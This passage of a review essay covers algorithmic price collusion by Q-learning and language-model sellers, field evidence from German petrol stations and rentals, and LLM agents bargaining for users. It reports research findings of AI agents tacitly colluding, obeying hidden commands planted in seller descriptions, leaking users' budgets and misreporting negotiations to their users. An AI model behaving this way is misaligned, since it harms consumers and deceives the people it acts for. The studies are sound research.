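| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one that ignores the future (δ = 0) | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one cannot see the other's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
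| Both ignore the future | 1.47 | about 0% |

Prices fell as the theory predicts, but possibly for a different reason. With δ at 0.95, the formula allows collusion even if the rival notices fewer than 2% of price cuts. A seller that cannot see prices can still see its own sales. In the two-price market, a rival's cut would reduce its share of customers from 36% to 13%, a drop it would easily notice.

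The new prices look more like those of a leader and a follower. In a typical run with unequal information, the seller without price data charged 1.60 and hardly changed its price, while the better-informed seller charged 1.55. If a rival stays at 1.60, the most profitable reply in a single round is about 1.53, so the better-informed seller was close to its best reply, as a fast retailer is against a slow one in Brown and MacKay's model. High prices of this kind don't depend on punishment, so they may be less fragile than the paper's title suggests.

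The percentages also make the remaining harm seem small because the monopoly price in this market is only 31% above the competitive one. If both sellers charged the average price in each row, Δ would be about 0.90 for two patient sellers, 0.49 when one ignores the future and 0.36 when one lacks price data. In the last two cases, firms would still collect between a third and a half of the extra profit from monopoly.

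A check with GPT-5-mini, a newer closed model, further weakens the case that high prices are fragile when sellers differ. Two patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive price, which is well above the monopoly price. The markup fell to 36% when one seller ignored the future and to 42% when one lacked price data. If both sellers charged the average price in each case, each would earn 0.239 when both were patient, compared with 0.333 and 0.318 in the other two cases. The differences between sellers therefore brought prices down to a more profitable level.

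A similar problem affects the results on the number of sellers. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, and conclude that collusion fades as more sellers join. But they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added, to 1.33 with four and about 1.31 with five. Against the correct benchmarks, four sellers charged about 23% above the competitive price, and the cheapest of the five sellers charged about 15% above it. More competition probably helps, but five sellers did not reach competitive prices within 1,000 rounds.

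Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version. Prices were 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as between two copies of the larger model, although they took more than twice as long to settle. This agrees with Lee's finding that using different models does not by itself bring competition. Differences in the sellers' goals or information lowered prices in the original experiments.

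### Firms that choose quantities, and Anthropic's agents

High prices also appear when firms choose quantities. Lee summarises an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents ran two firms that could both make the same two products. Each firm had lower costs for one of them. Without communicating, the agents divided the market, and each withdrew from the product its rival could make at lower cost. Some specialisation is efficient, since the lower-cost producer should make more, but it harms customers when each firm then restricts output as the only seller.

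Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) used the same setting to compare pairs of identical models with pairs from different companies, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Lee, mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones. This supports Lee's own result from a different game, although that game had four sellers instead of two.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents and lists collusion, sabotage and poor coordination among the failures. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the study, says that agents coordinated on prices through public signals without communicating directly, and links this to the similar behavior of agents that share an underlying model. A shared model could plausibly explain coordination between copies, but it is not essential, since Lee's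 most profitable market combined Gemini with Claude.

### Bans in the prompt and penalties outside it

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that two patient GPT-5-mini sellers given this instruction charged 1.04, barely above the unit cost of 1. At that price, each would earn about 0.022 a round, a tenth of the competitive profit. A firm could obey the law without giving up that much profit, so it would probably reword the prompt. The instruction may not be the only cause of the low price, because GPT-5-mini sellers that ignored the future charged almost the same price without it.

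Other models respond less. Garra found that a warning in the prompt reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's high prices but did not eliminate them. Lee reports that in experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside the agents did. A regulator could not rely on one approved sentence to work for every model, and would have trouble checking which prompt a firm used.

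Garra also deducted from each seller's earnings an amount representing the damages it could expect to pay for overcharging. The idea comes from the economist Joseph Harrington's theory of cartels, in which damages that grow with the price lower the long-run price, while a fixed fine leaves it unchanged because the fine does not depend on the overcharge. The deductions brought prices under the profit prompt close to the competitive level and removed the clear difference between the two prompts. A real authority would first need to estimate the competitive price, which the experimenter can calculate.

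Adding an active seller that set its prices at random had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with such a seller. This suggests that a new competitor can disrupt high prices even without a clever strategy. But the original sellers were then charging less than would have been profitable for them, so the experiment does not show where prices would settle once they adapted.

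### Why the results differ, and how to settle the question

The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Language models often price above the competitive level when they see detailed price histories and a prompt that stresses long-run profit, and this can happen within a few dozen or a few hundred rounds. Rivals built on different models do not reliably prevent it. Prices fall most when the sellers have less information, or when the prompt draws attention to undercutting or tells them to ignore the future.

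Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers measure outcomes. Lee's GPT sellers look competitive if judged by their profits, but they charged more than a cartel would. The results for five sellers look competitive only when compared with a benchmark for two sellers. Many of the samples are also small. Δ varied so much between runs of Lee's all-Gemini market that a study would need about 60 runs of each of two such markets to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between them. Lee ran each market 20 times, Keppo and colleagues ran theirs five or ten times, and Bichler and colleagues ran each mixed market once.

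Cost has also limited researchers to small or older models, and none of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026. This matters because the first two views make opposite predictions about stronger models. If high prices come from mistakes, more capable models should find the profitable price cuts that weaker models miss, and prices should fall. If high prices come from correctly predicting that rivals would punish a price cut, more capable models should sustain high prices at least as well.

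A decisive experiment would put the strongest models from several companies in the same market, with reasoning switched on, and would also test weaker models from the same companies. Each model would compete against copies of itself and against the others, given either raw histories or summaries, and under each of Fish and colleagues' two prompts. The researchers would compare prices and profits with the correct benchmark for each number of sellers, and run every combination often enough to detect moderate differences.

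Once prices had settled, the researchers would search for a lasting price cut that is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with Q-learners against frozen rivals, but here the rivals would continue to respond. The search is fairly easy with language-model agents, because researchers can restart them from the same point as often as they like. Repeating it in markets that mix different models would show whether any punishment for price cuts still works when the rivals are not copies of each other.

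## Do algorithms raise prices more than the people they replace?

The experiments with language models, like the earlier Q-learning simulations, compare the algorithms' prices with the Nash equilibrium of the stage game. But people who set prices by hand often charge more than that too. When a firm hands its pricing to software, the effect on customers is the difference between the software's price and the one a manager would have set. That difference can be much smaller than the gap between the software's price and the equilibrium price, and in some experiments the software charges less than people do.

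### People and algorithms in one market

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and Q-learning sellers into the same simple market. In each round, 60 simulated customers buy one unit each from the cheapest seller, provided the price is no higher than 4. Production costs nothing, sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and sellers who tie split the customers. The monopoly price is 4, and Werner takes 1 as the competitive price. (With two sellers, a price of 2 is also an equilibrium of the stage game, so this benchmark is a little strict.)

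The 313 participants played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds and never faced the same person in more than one game. They knew which rivals were algorithms, but not what rule those algorithms followed. The algorithms had learned by playing each other in simulations and did not keep learning during the experiment.

| Sellers | Independent observations | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 10 | 2.48 |
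| 1 person, 1 algorithm | 32 | 2.61 |
| 2 algorithms | 1,000 simulations | 3.97 |
| 3 people | 7 | 1.86 |
| 2 people, 1 algorithm | 7 | 1.32 |
| 1 person, 2 algorithms | 21 | 2.48 |
| 3 algorithms | 1,000 simulations | 2.26 |

Two algorithms charge almost the monopoly price. Replacing only one of two people makes no significant difference.

People quickly learned to charge more, which their average prices don't show. Pairs of people charged 2.14 in their first game and 2.84 in their last. With two algorithms, customers pay 2.97 more than the competitive price, but only 1.13 more than they pay with two experienced people. In markets with three sellers, people's prices rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the last, when they did not differ significantly from those of three algorithms.

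People also needed far less practice than the algorithms. They had played 42 rounds before the last game began. In the two-seller simulations, the algorithms explore by setting random prices, and about 460 million rounds pass before fewer than 1% of prices are random.

Werner chose the algorithm's settings as a profit-seeking firm might, by looking for strategies that earn well, are hard to exploit and recover after a price cut. The choice matters most with three sellers. Across the full range of settings, 53% of strategies in those markets charged the competitive price. With the chosen settings, hardly any did, but 38% kept prices high without punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues' account therefore fits most of the two-seller markets, where a price cut was unprofitable in 81% of simulations. Faulty learning explains a good part of the high prices in three-seller markets.

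### How people play against a fixed rule

In Werner's experiment, people competed against an algorithm that used win-stay, lose-shift, the rule that den Boer and colleagues found in their two-price market. The algorithm charges 4 if every seller charged 4 in the last round, or if every seller charged 1. After nearly any other combination, it charges 1.

A person can try to exploit this rule by charging 3 whenever the algorithm is about to charge 4, and 1 in the round after. This earns more than staying at 4 in a market of three, but not in a market of two. Against two algorithms, it earns 180 and then 20, an average of 100 a round, compared with 80 from staying at 4. Against one algorithm, it earns 180 and then 30, an average of 105, compared with 120 from staying at 4.

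Werner estimated which strategies people used in the last game. Against one algorithm, about 61% always charged 4, 29% alternated between 3 and 1, and 10% always charged 1. Against two algorithms, the share that always charged 4 fell to 48%, and 22% always charged 1, even though always charging 1 earns an average of only 40 a round. The algorithm's rule never changed, so the differences between these markets come entirely from the people.

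Two people facing one algorithm have a harder task, because both must charge 4 in the same round to keep the algorithm at 4. Most failed and ended up charging 1. Prices were lower than among three people, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.07).

Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found the opposite in markets with the same make-up. Their 309 participants chose between a high and a low price, and the algorithm was a version of tit-for-tat that the researchers wrote themselves. It started with the high price, then charged it in each later round with a probability equal to the share of its two rivals that had done so in the previous round.

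In half of the sessions, participants knew only that there was a 50% chance of an algorithm in their market. By the last game of these sessions, sellers in markets with an algorithm chose the high price 51% of the time, compared with 22% in all-human markets. When participants knew for certain whether their market had an algorithm, the figures were 38% and 28%, and the difference was not statistically significant. These figures include the algorithm's own choices, but the markets rank in the same order when only people's choices are counted.

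The difference between the two rules probably explains much of the conflict. When only one of its two rivals charges the high price, tit-for-tat still charges it half of the time. People in that position did so 26% of the time, and Werner's algorithm would have dropped to the competitive price. A rule that sometimes keeps its price high can lead two hesitant people to high prices, while one that always drops its price makes them start over each time. Normann and Sternberg's market also has only two prices, which makes it easier to coordinate.

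Keeping the price high while a rival undercuts it reduces the profit of the firm using the algorithm. If all three sellers charge the high price, each earns 800, but if one undercuts the other two, it earns 1,440 and they earn nothing. Firms with the algorithm earned significantly less than their rivals, so each firm would prefer another to adopt it first.

Participants did not connect the high prices with software. On average, people in all-human markets put the chance that an algorithm had been present at 58%, while people who had played with one put it at 46%. They seem to have expected an algorithm to compete harder than a person would. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) ran online experiments with two kinds of learning algorithm, one that imitated people and one that maximised profit, and found that people's cooperation depended on which kind they faced.

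### Games in which people cooperate and algorithms do not

A single market can't show whether algorithms are generally better than people at keeping prices high. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of people with pairs of Q-learners, but not mixed pairs, in 12 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players defect, each gets 25. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12. The versions combine three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48) with four discount factors δ (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95). The human data come from earlier experiments and from new sessions with 240 participants.

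With Calvano and colleagues' standard settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 games, and significantly more in eight. The widest gap was at a reward of 40 and δ = 0.75, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and algorithms 0.35%. The comparison slightly favours the algorithms, because the human figures include rounds in which people were still learning, while the algorithms' figures start after training.

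More exploration reversed the result in the games where cooperation is easiest. Kasberger and colleagues raised the number of purely random trials for each table entry from about 20 to 1,000. At δ = 0.95, the algorithms then cooperated 2 percentage points more than people when the reward was 40 and 4 points more when it was 48, but still 44 points less when it was 32.

This helps to explain why Werner's pairs of algorithms did so well. In Werner's market, a seller gains 60 once by undercutting the monopoly price, while the monopoly price earns each seller 90 more per round than the competitive price. The ratio of these gains is two thirds, the same as in Kasberger and colleagues' game with a reward of 40, and δ is 0.95 in both studies. The algorithms Werner chose also explore heavily. The two studies' results are therefore consistent where they overlap, and Werner's market happens to suit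 algorithms.

People and algorithms also cooperate in different ways. In the four games with the highest rewards and most patience, tit-for-tat and grim trigger account for 83% to 95% of people's strategies. The algorithms often learned win-stay, lose-shift, or an odd rule that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two algorithms with the odd rule alternate between cooperating and defecting. At a reward of 48, either could defect in every cooperative round and earn 50 instead, without reducing its later payoffs, so this is another learning error that raises profits. The error depends on training with a single partner. When Kasberger and colleagues changed partners during training in larger groups, the odd rule disappeared and grim trigger became common, but people still tended to cooperate more than the algorithms.

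### When managers can refuse or overrule the software

Firms choose whether to use pricing software, and many keep a manager who can overrule it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) studied these choices with 300 participants in a two-seller version of Werner's market, using the same algorithm. A hundred participants set prices themselves, a hundred could hand all decisions in a game to the algorithm, and a hundred could ask for its recommendations and were free to ignore them. The researchers told participants that the algorithm could increase profits.

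Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and the condition. Adoption was higher when people could overrule the algorithm, but fell with experience in both conditions. In the first of five games, prices were highest where people could hand over control completely. By the last game, people without any algorithm charged significantly more than people in either other group.

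The payoffs show why users lost interest. Against a rival who alternates between 3 and 1, the algorithm sells nothing in one round and earns 30 in the next, so it averages 15 per round while the rival averages 105. The rival would have earned more by staying at 4, but the algorithm's user loses more from the rival's impatience than the rival does.

This result fits the view that the people behind the agents are the real players. The algorithm could sustain monopoly prices against a copy of itself, but users' choices made the market more competitive than one without software. How far this applies to real markets depends on how firms use their tools. Normann and colleagues cite a hotel-pricing system that only advises managers. By contrast, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that, according to developers of fuel-pricing software, a large majority of their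 customers let the program run without intervention.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. AI pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, and German disclosure rules provide detailed data on every station's prices. Nobody had published a list of the stations that bought the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones used it from how their prices behaved.

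According to Clark and Ershov, two of the four researchers, the team tracked how many times a day each station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. They found the week in which each measure changed most sharply, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when software suppliers were promoting their products.

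Simply comparing stations that adopted the software with those that did not would be misleading, since a capable manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on decisions at brand headquarters, which can train staff or subsidise new equipment. Such support should make a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its own manager. The researchers could not observe headquarters' decisions, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

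Margins rose only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted a pricing algorithm. Clark and Ershov estimate that margins then rose by almost 40% relative to markets where no station adopted one.

The estimates have changed between versions of the study. Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in an overview of research on algorithmic collusion, report earlier figures of 9% on average and 28% (2.2 cents a litre) where both stations in a two-station market adopted. The Marketing Science Institute's announcement of a 2024 talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024) gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. The methods and the markets covered also changed, so these figures are hard to compare exactly, but the pattern is the same in each version.

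The overview also estimates that universal adoption could cost German drivers nearly 500 million euros a year, based on a price rise of half a cent a litre. It assumes that each of 47 million cars uses 40 litres a week. At 7 litres per 100 kilometres, that is almost 30,000 kilometres a year, far more than most cars cover, so the true cost would be lower.

Unlike most simulations, this study compares software with the people who set prices before it. As in Werner's study, prices changed little when one of two sellers in a market used an algorithm, and rose when both did. Clark and Ershov note that the increases are about as large as earlier estimates of how much coordination, including coordination between people, raises petrol margins. The software may therefore have brought German stations' margins to a level that human sellers elsewhere had reached without it.

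### What else could explain the petrol margins

Better demand forecasts could raise margins without weakening competition. If so, they should also help stations with no local competitor, but those stations saw no significant gain in margins in the 2021 estimates. This is good evidence that forecasting isn't the whole explanation, although a station alone in its postcode may still compete with one just across the boundary.

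Another objection is that the adoption dates are hidden, so the test could mistake other changes in pricing for software adoption. A station might start changing its prices more often because it has a new owner or because a local price war has ended. Random mistakes would usually make the measured effect too small, but mistakes that coincide with changes in local competition could make it too large. Using headquarters' decisions reduces this problem, but a brand that promotes software may also change its pricing policy at the same time, and the method would attribute the effects of both to the software.

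In the 2021 estimates, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. Assad, Calvano and colleagues argue that this delay suggests the software learned to collude, which takes time, because software that merely failed to compete would have raised margins immediately. Clark and Ershov add that where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

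Both clues fit the view that algorithms learn to punish price cuts, but neither proves it. Adopters were identified partly by how fast they respond, so their faster responses partly reflect that selection. Only the difference between their responses to cuts and to rises is independent evidence. The delay is too short for the stations' software to have learned to collude from scratch as Calvano and colleagues' sellers did. Those sellers needed 850,000 rounds, while a station that changes its price ten times a day makes about 3,650 changes in a year. The software does, however, train on historical data before it sets any prices.

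Faulty demand models could also explain a delayed rise in margins. Baek and colleagues prove that when two firms leave each other out of their demand models, a first round of price experiments may not raise prices, but a second round around the resulting prices always will. Software that firms retrain from time to time might therefore raise margins late and without any punishment. The suppliers say that their programs take rivals' prices into account, which counts against this explanation.

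Commitment through speed fits the German pattern less well. In Brown and MacKay's two-seller example, one fast seller is enough to raise prices and the effect disappears when both are fast, which is the reverse of what happened in Germany.

Shared software is harder to rule out as an explanation for the higher margins. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted a program from one developer, a2i Systems. If both stations in a town used it, margins might have risen because the program coordinated them or passed information between them, or because two copies of the same program responded alike. Assad and colleagues could not see which program each station used, so Clark and Ershov call for a census of the software in use. This would show whether margins rise as much when competing stations have different suppliers.

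### Simple repricers on Amazon and Bol.com

Petrol stations sell nearly the same product, and in many places only two or three compete. Bichler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers still disagree about how serious a threat self-learning algorithms pose in other markets.

Online shops often use pricing software that is too simple to learn. Musolff studied the pricing decisions of independent sellers on Amazon and, according to Normann and Sternberg, concluded that simple algorithms can make tacit collusion easier by "reducing the set of available strategies".

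Werner's market can illustrate how fewer options might raise prices. Suppose two sellers each charge 4 and earn 120. A seller who changes prices by hand could cut to 3 and earn 180 before the rival noticed. If the rival's software matches any cut immediately, both sellers end up charging 3 and earning 90. The matching rule makes undercutting unprofitable, so neither program has to learn to avoid it. This is the version of the commitment view in which algorithms react to each other.

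Wieting and Sapi reached a similar conclusion about Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands. According to Normann and Sternberg, Wieting and Sapi found that most of the software used simple if-then rules, and suggested that successful collusion may depend on managers' ability to commit to simple strategies. Werner cites another study of Bol.com, by Hanspach and colleagues (2024), in which outcomes varied with the exact number of algorithms in the market. That agrees with the laboratory results for three sellers, where a second algorithm undid the effect of the first.

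Other causes of price changes are at least as plausible on these platforms as at petrol stations. Researchers often have to infer which sellers use repricing software from the prices themselves. Sellers may also buy the software when they expect more competition, which could make it appear to lower prices, or when they enter a profitable market, which could make it appear to raise them. The platform's choice of which offer to display affects how much a seller gains from cutting its price, and a change in that choice could shift many sellers' prices at once.

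Self-learning tools are less rare than they were. Werner reports that Calzolari and Hanspach found that 27% of companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning. This figure relies on the companies' own descriptions and does not measure how many sellers use each product.

### Rents

Apartment rental is the clearest case in which competitors may share both software and data. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) studied algorithmic pricing in American apartment buildings. Normann and colleagues list this study among the field studies in which such pricing raised prices or markups, or supported coordination.

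Rents may rise after landlords adopt software for several reasons. The software might detect strong demand sooner than a manager does, but then it should also cut rents sooner when demand is weak. A supplier that serves several landlords might use one landlord's data to advise another. The landlords' programs might also misestimate demand in the same direction without exchanging any information.

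In Baek and colleagues' Boston simulation, which used Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates, rents rose even though each landlord's program worked separately, so rents can rise without landlords sharing software or data. But the simulation doesn't measure how much of Boston's actual rents is due to software. If software had already raised the observed rents, the competitive benchmark would be too high.

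Tenants need different remedies depending on whether a common supplier coordinates landlords or separate programs make the same mistake. A ban on shared data would help in the first case but do nothing in the second. American lawsuits over rental software mainly concern the first case.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Friberg had records of which Swedish petrol stations used which algorithm, while the German study had no equivalent data. Logs of what each program received, estimated and recommended would be even more useful, because their contents would differ depending on which of the competing explanations is correct.

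If punishment keeps prices high, rivals that keep learning should eventually discover that they can safely undercut a program that temporarily loses its feed of their prices. If faulty demand models are responsible, the logged estimates of customers' sensitivity to price should be lower than the sensitivity measured when a firm varies its prices at random. If the cause is commitment through speed, prices should move when a firm changes how often it updates them, even if it keeps the same pricing rule. The logs would also need to include the costs and profit targets that users enter, and every time a manager overrules the program. Without those entries, a researcher could easily blame an algorithm for a price that its user chose.

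A supplier could compare its software with human managers by switching it on in randomly chosen towns at different dates, while managers in the remaining towns went on setting prices by hand. It would have to randomise whole towns rather than single stations, because the German effect appeared only where all local stations had adopted the software. Some towns would need programs from different suppliers, to separate the effect of automation from that of shared software. The trial would also have to run for well over a year, because in Germany almost no effect appeared in the first year after adoption.

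## Do agents that bargain for people get them what they want?

In most of the markets covered so far, software sets prices for sellers while customers shop for themselves. Buyers are now starting to use agents too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses language-model agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that an agent on Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu haggles for individual sellers. When both sides delegate, the price depends partly on which agent each side has.

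### What a faithful agent would do

A faithful agent gets the outcome its user would choose if they had the agent's information and skill, within the limits the user set. That outcome isn't always the lowest price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, one participant wanted colleagues to think of them as nice and "not a haggler". An agent that bargained with a colleague over every dollar would have failed this user. An agent can also serve its user badly while staying within their limit, for example by paying 95 when the limit is 100 but the seller would have taken 75.

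Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built tests of faithfulness from five duties in American agency law:

- loyalty: never accept terms worse than the user's limit
- obedience: ask before going beyond the authority the user gave
- confidentiality: keep the user's limit and sensitive facts from the other side
- candour: make no false claims on the user's behalf, and report offers to the user accurately
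- diligence: pursue the available remedies when the other side stonewalls

A user's instructions can conflict with each other. In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, Schrage describes a finance chief who tells an agent to flag any contract renewal over 5%, then orders it at 11pm to push one through. Schrage thinks the agent should record the conflict and tell the user about it.

### Dividing a gain of 40

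Suppose a buyer values a used bicycle at 100 and supplying it costs the seller 60. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains always add up to 40. At a price of 80, each gains 20.

If the seller's agent bargains slightly better and gets 82 instead of the even price of 80, the price is only 2.5% higher, but the buyer's gain falls by 10%, from 20 to 18, and the seller's rises to 22. Over 50 such purchases the buyer loses 100, which equals its gain from five purchases at the even price.

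A buyer with the weaker agent may still be right to use it. Suppose the buyer values the item at 100 and could get it for 80 by haggling in person, while the agent would pay 82. If haggling takes time worth 5 to the buyer, it leaves a net gain of 15, while using the agent leaves 18. The agent is the better choice at any price below 85.

### Stronger and weaker models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over real electronics, vehicles and properties. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

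The baseline was a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator. Giving the buyer a weaker agent (GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model) raised the average price by 1% to 2%. Giving the seller a weaker agent lowered it by 7% to 14%. These figures come from only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The percentages understate the seller's loss, because the seller has to cover costs out of the price. In the bicycle example, lowering the price by 14%, to about 69, cuts the seller's gain from 20 to 9.

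Weaker agents also broke their users' limits more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6%, compared with 3% or less for the stronger models. When the budget was above the retail price, some agents revealed it and then paid more than retail. Agents also won smaller discounts when they had more to spend, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points across the budgets. Part of that gap arises because a buyer with a small budget can only afford deals at low prices. Still, the gap gives users a reason to understate their budgets, much as firms in the meta-game misreport their costs.

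Newer models make fewer outright mistakes. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which only the buyer had private information about demand. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the flagship models never did.

How the surplus was divided depended more on which company made the model than on how capable the model was. When both sides used models from the same company, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI, 50% with Google and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Within a company, the stronger model had a small advantage. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. But Qwen's flagship kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' flagships, so a user can't assume that a more capable model bargains better.

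How patient the prompt told each agent to be mattered most of all. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the division of surplus that the experiment's design could explain. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers shows why patience helps. Suppose each round of delay multiplies the buyer's gain by δ₁ and the seller's by δ₂. If the buyer makes the first offer, the buyer's share is

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁ × δ₂)

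With both factors at 0.90, the buyer gets 53% of the 40, at a price of about 79. If the buyer's agent bargains as if its factor were 0.95, the share rises to 69% and the price falls to about 72. Users can choose this setting freely, however patient they really are. But both agents in the experiment were told in their prompts how patient each side was, and a real seller's agent would have no reason to believe such a claim.

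### A market among colleagues

In Anthropic's experiment, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. Two used Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants later exchanged the actual goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

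On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer both times. Participants in the real market made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each, so a weaker agent would cost its user roughly $14 in total. That could be an overestimate if Opus was also better at picking out promising deals. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for sellers' asking prices.

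Users showed little sign of noticing the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. In another 28 comparisons, people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other saw both sets of results; 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. The sample is too small to show whether people can tell the difference. It would be harder to tell in an ordinary market, because a buyer never sees what a better agent would have paid.

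### First offers and long lists

Finding the right seller can matter more than haggling over the price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or contractors. The customers' agents could search, question businesses, and pay. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as particular dishes and outdoor seating. An order was worth twice the items' average price to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise.

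GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses. With ordinary keyword search, agents on the leading proprietary models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest matching menu without checking for the required features, so questioning businesses seems to help. But the experiment compared the agents with simple rules, so it doesn't show whether they would beat human shoppers.

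Giving agents more options reduced customers' gains. When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

Agents also tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Suppose three sellers offer the bicycle at 90, 80 and 70, in that order. An agent that accepts the first offer leaves its user a gain of 10 instead of 30. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then gain more from replying faster than from improving their products or prices.

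Some businesses in the simulation cheated by adding fake awards or hidden commands to their descriptions. The commands often diverted all payments to the cheating business when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or small open models, but agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost immune.

### What the agent tells each side

An agent can give away its user's bargaining position in a single sentence. Liu tested 17 open-weight models in disputes and sales, against a scripted opponent that offers exactly the user's limit (the worst terms the user would accept) once it learns what that is. A careful rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain on average, but nothing when it added one sentence that revealed the limit. The language models revealed it in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model, and 48% of the models' agreements involved a breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality.

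The scripted opponent is harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit the other side's limit even when they know it. But larger models leak private information too. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget while negotiating a rental.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested agents built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models in scheduling and shopping tasks. The agents finished nearly every task, but often got much less for their users than they could have.

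Agents tend to get better deals when they can consult the user during a negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could consult a simulated user with agents that had only written instructions. Across 11,200 negotiations, consultation raised payouts by 13.7% on average. The agents also misreported the negotiation to their own users in 13% of runs. One told its user that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Rates of any misconduct towards users ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A user's approval is therefore a weak safeguard if everything the user knows comes from the agent. Giving the user a direct record of the offers would make it stronger.

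### Agents that also work for a platform

Better bargaining skill does not help users if the agent's provider profits from a worse deal. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) gives the example of shopping sites that charge sellers a percentage of the price. With a 10% fee, a site earns 9 from a bicycle sold at 90 and 8 from the same bicycle sold at 80. If the site steers the buyer to the more expensive offer, it earns 1 more and the buyer pays 10 more.

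People are easy to steer in conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly chosen fifth of the titles were sponsored.

| How the site promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| High placement in ordinary search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
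| First place in a chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

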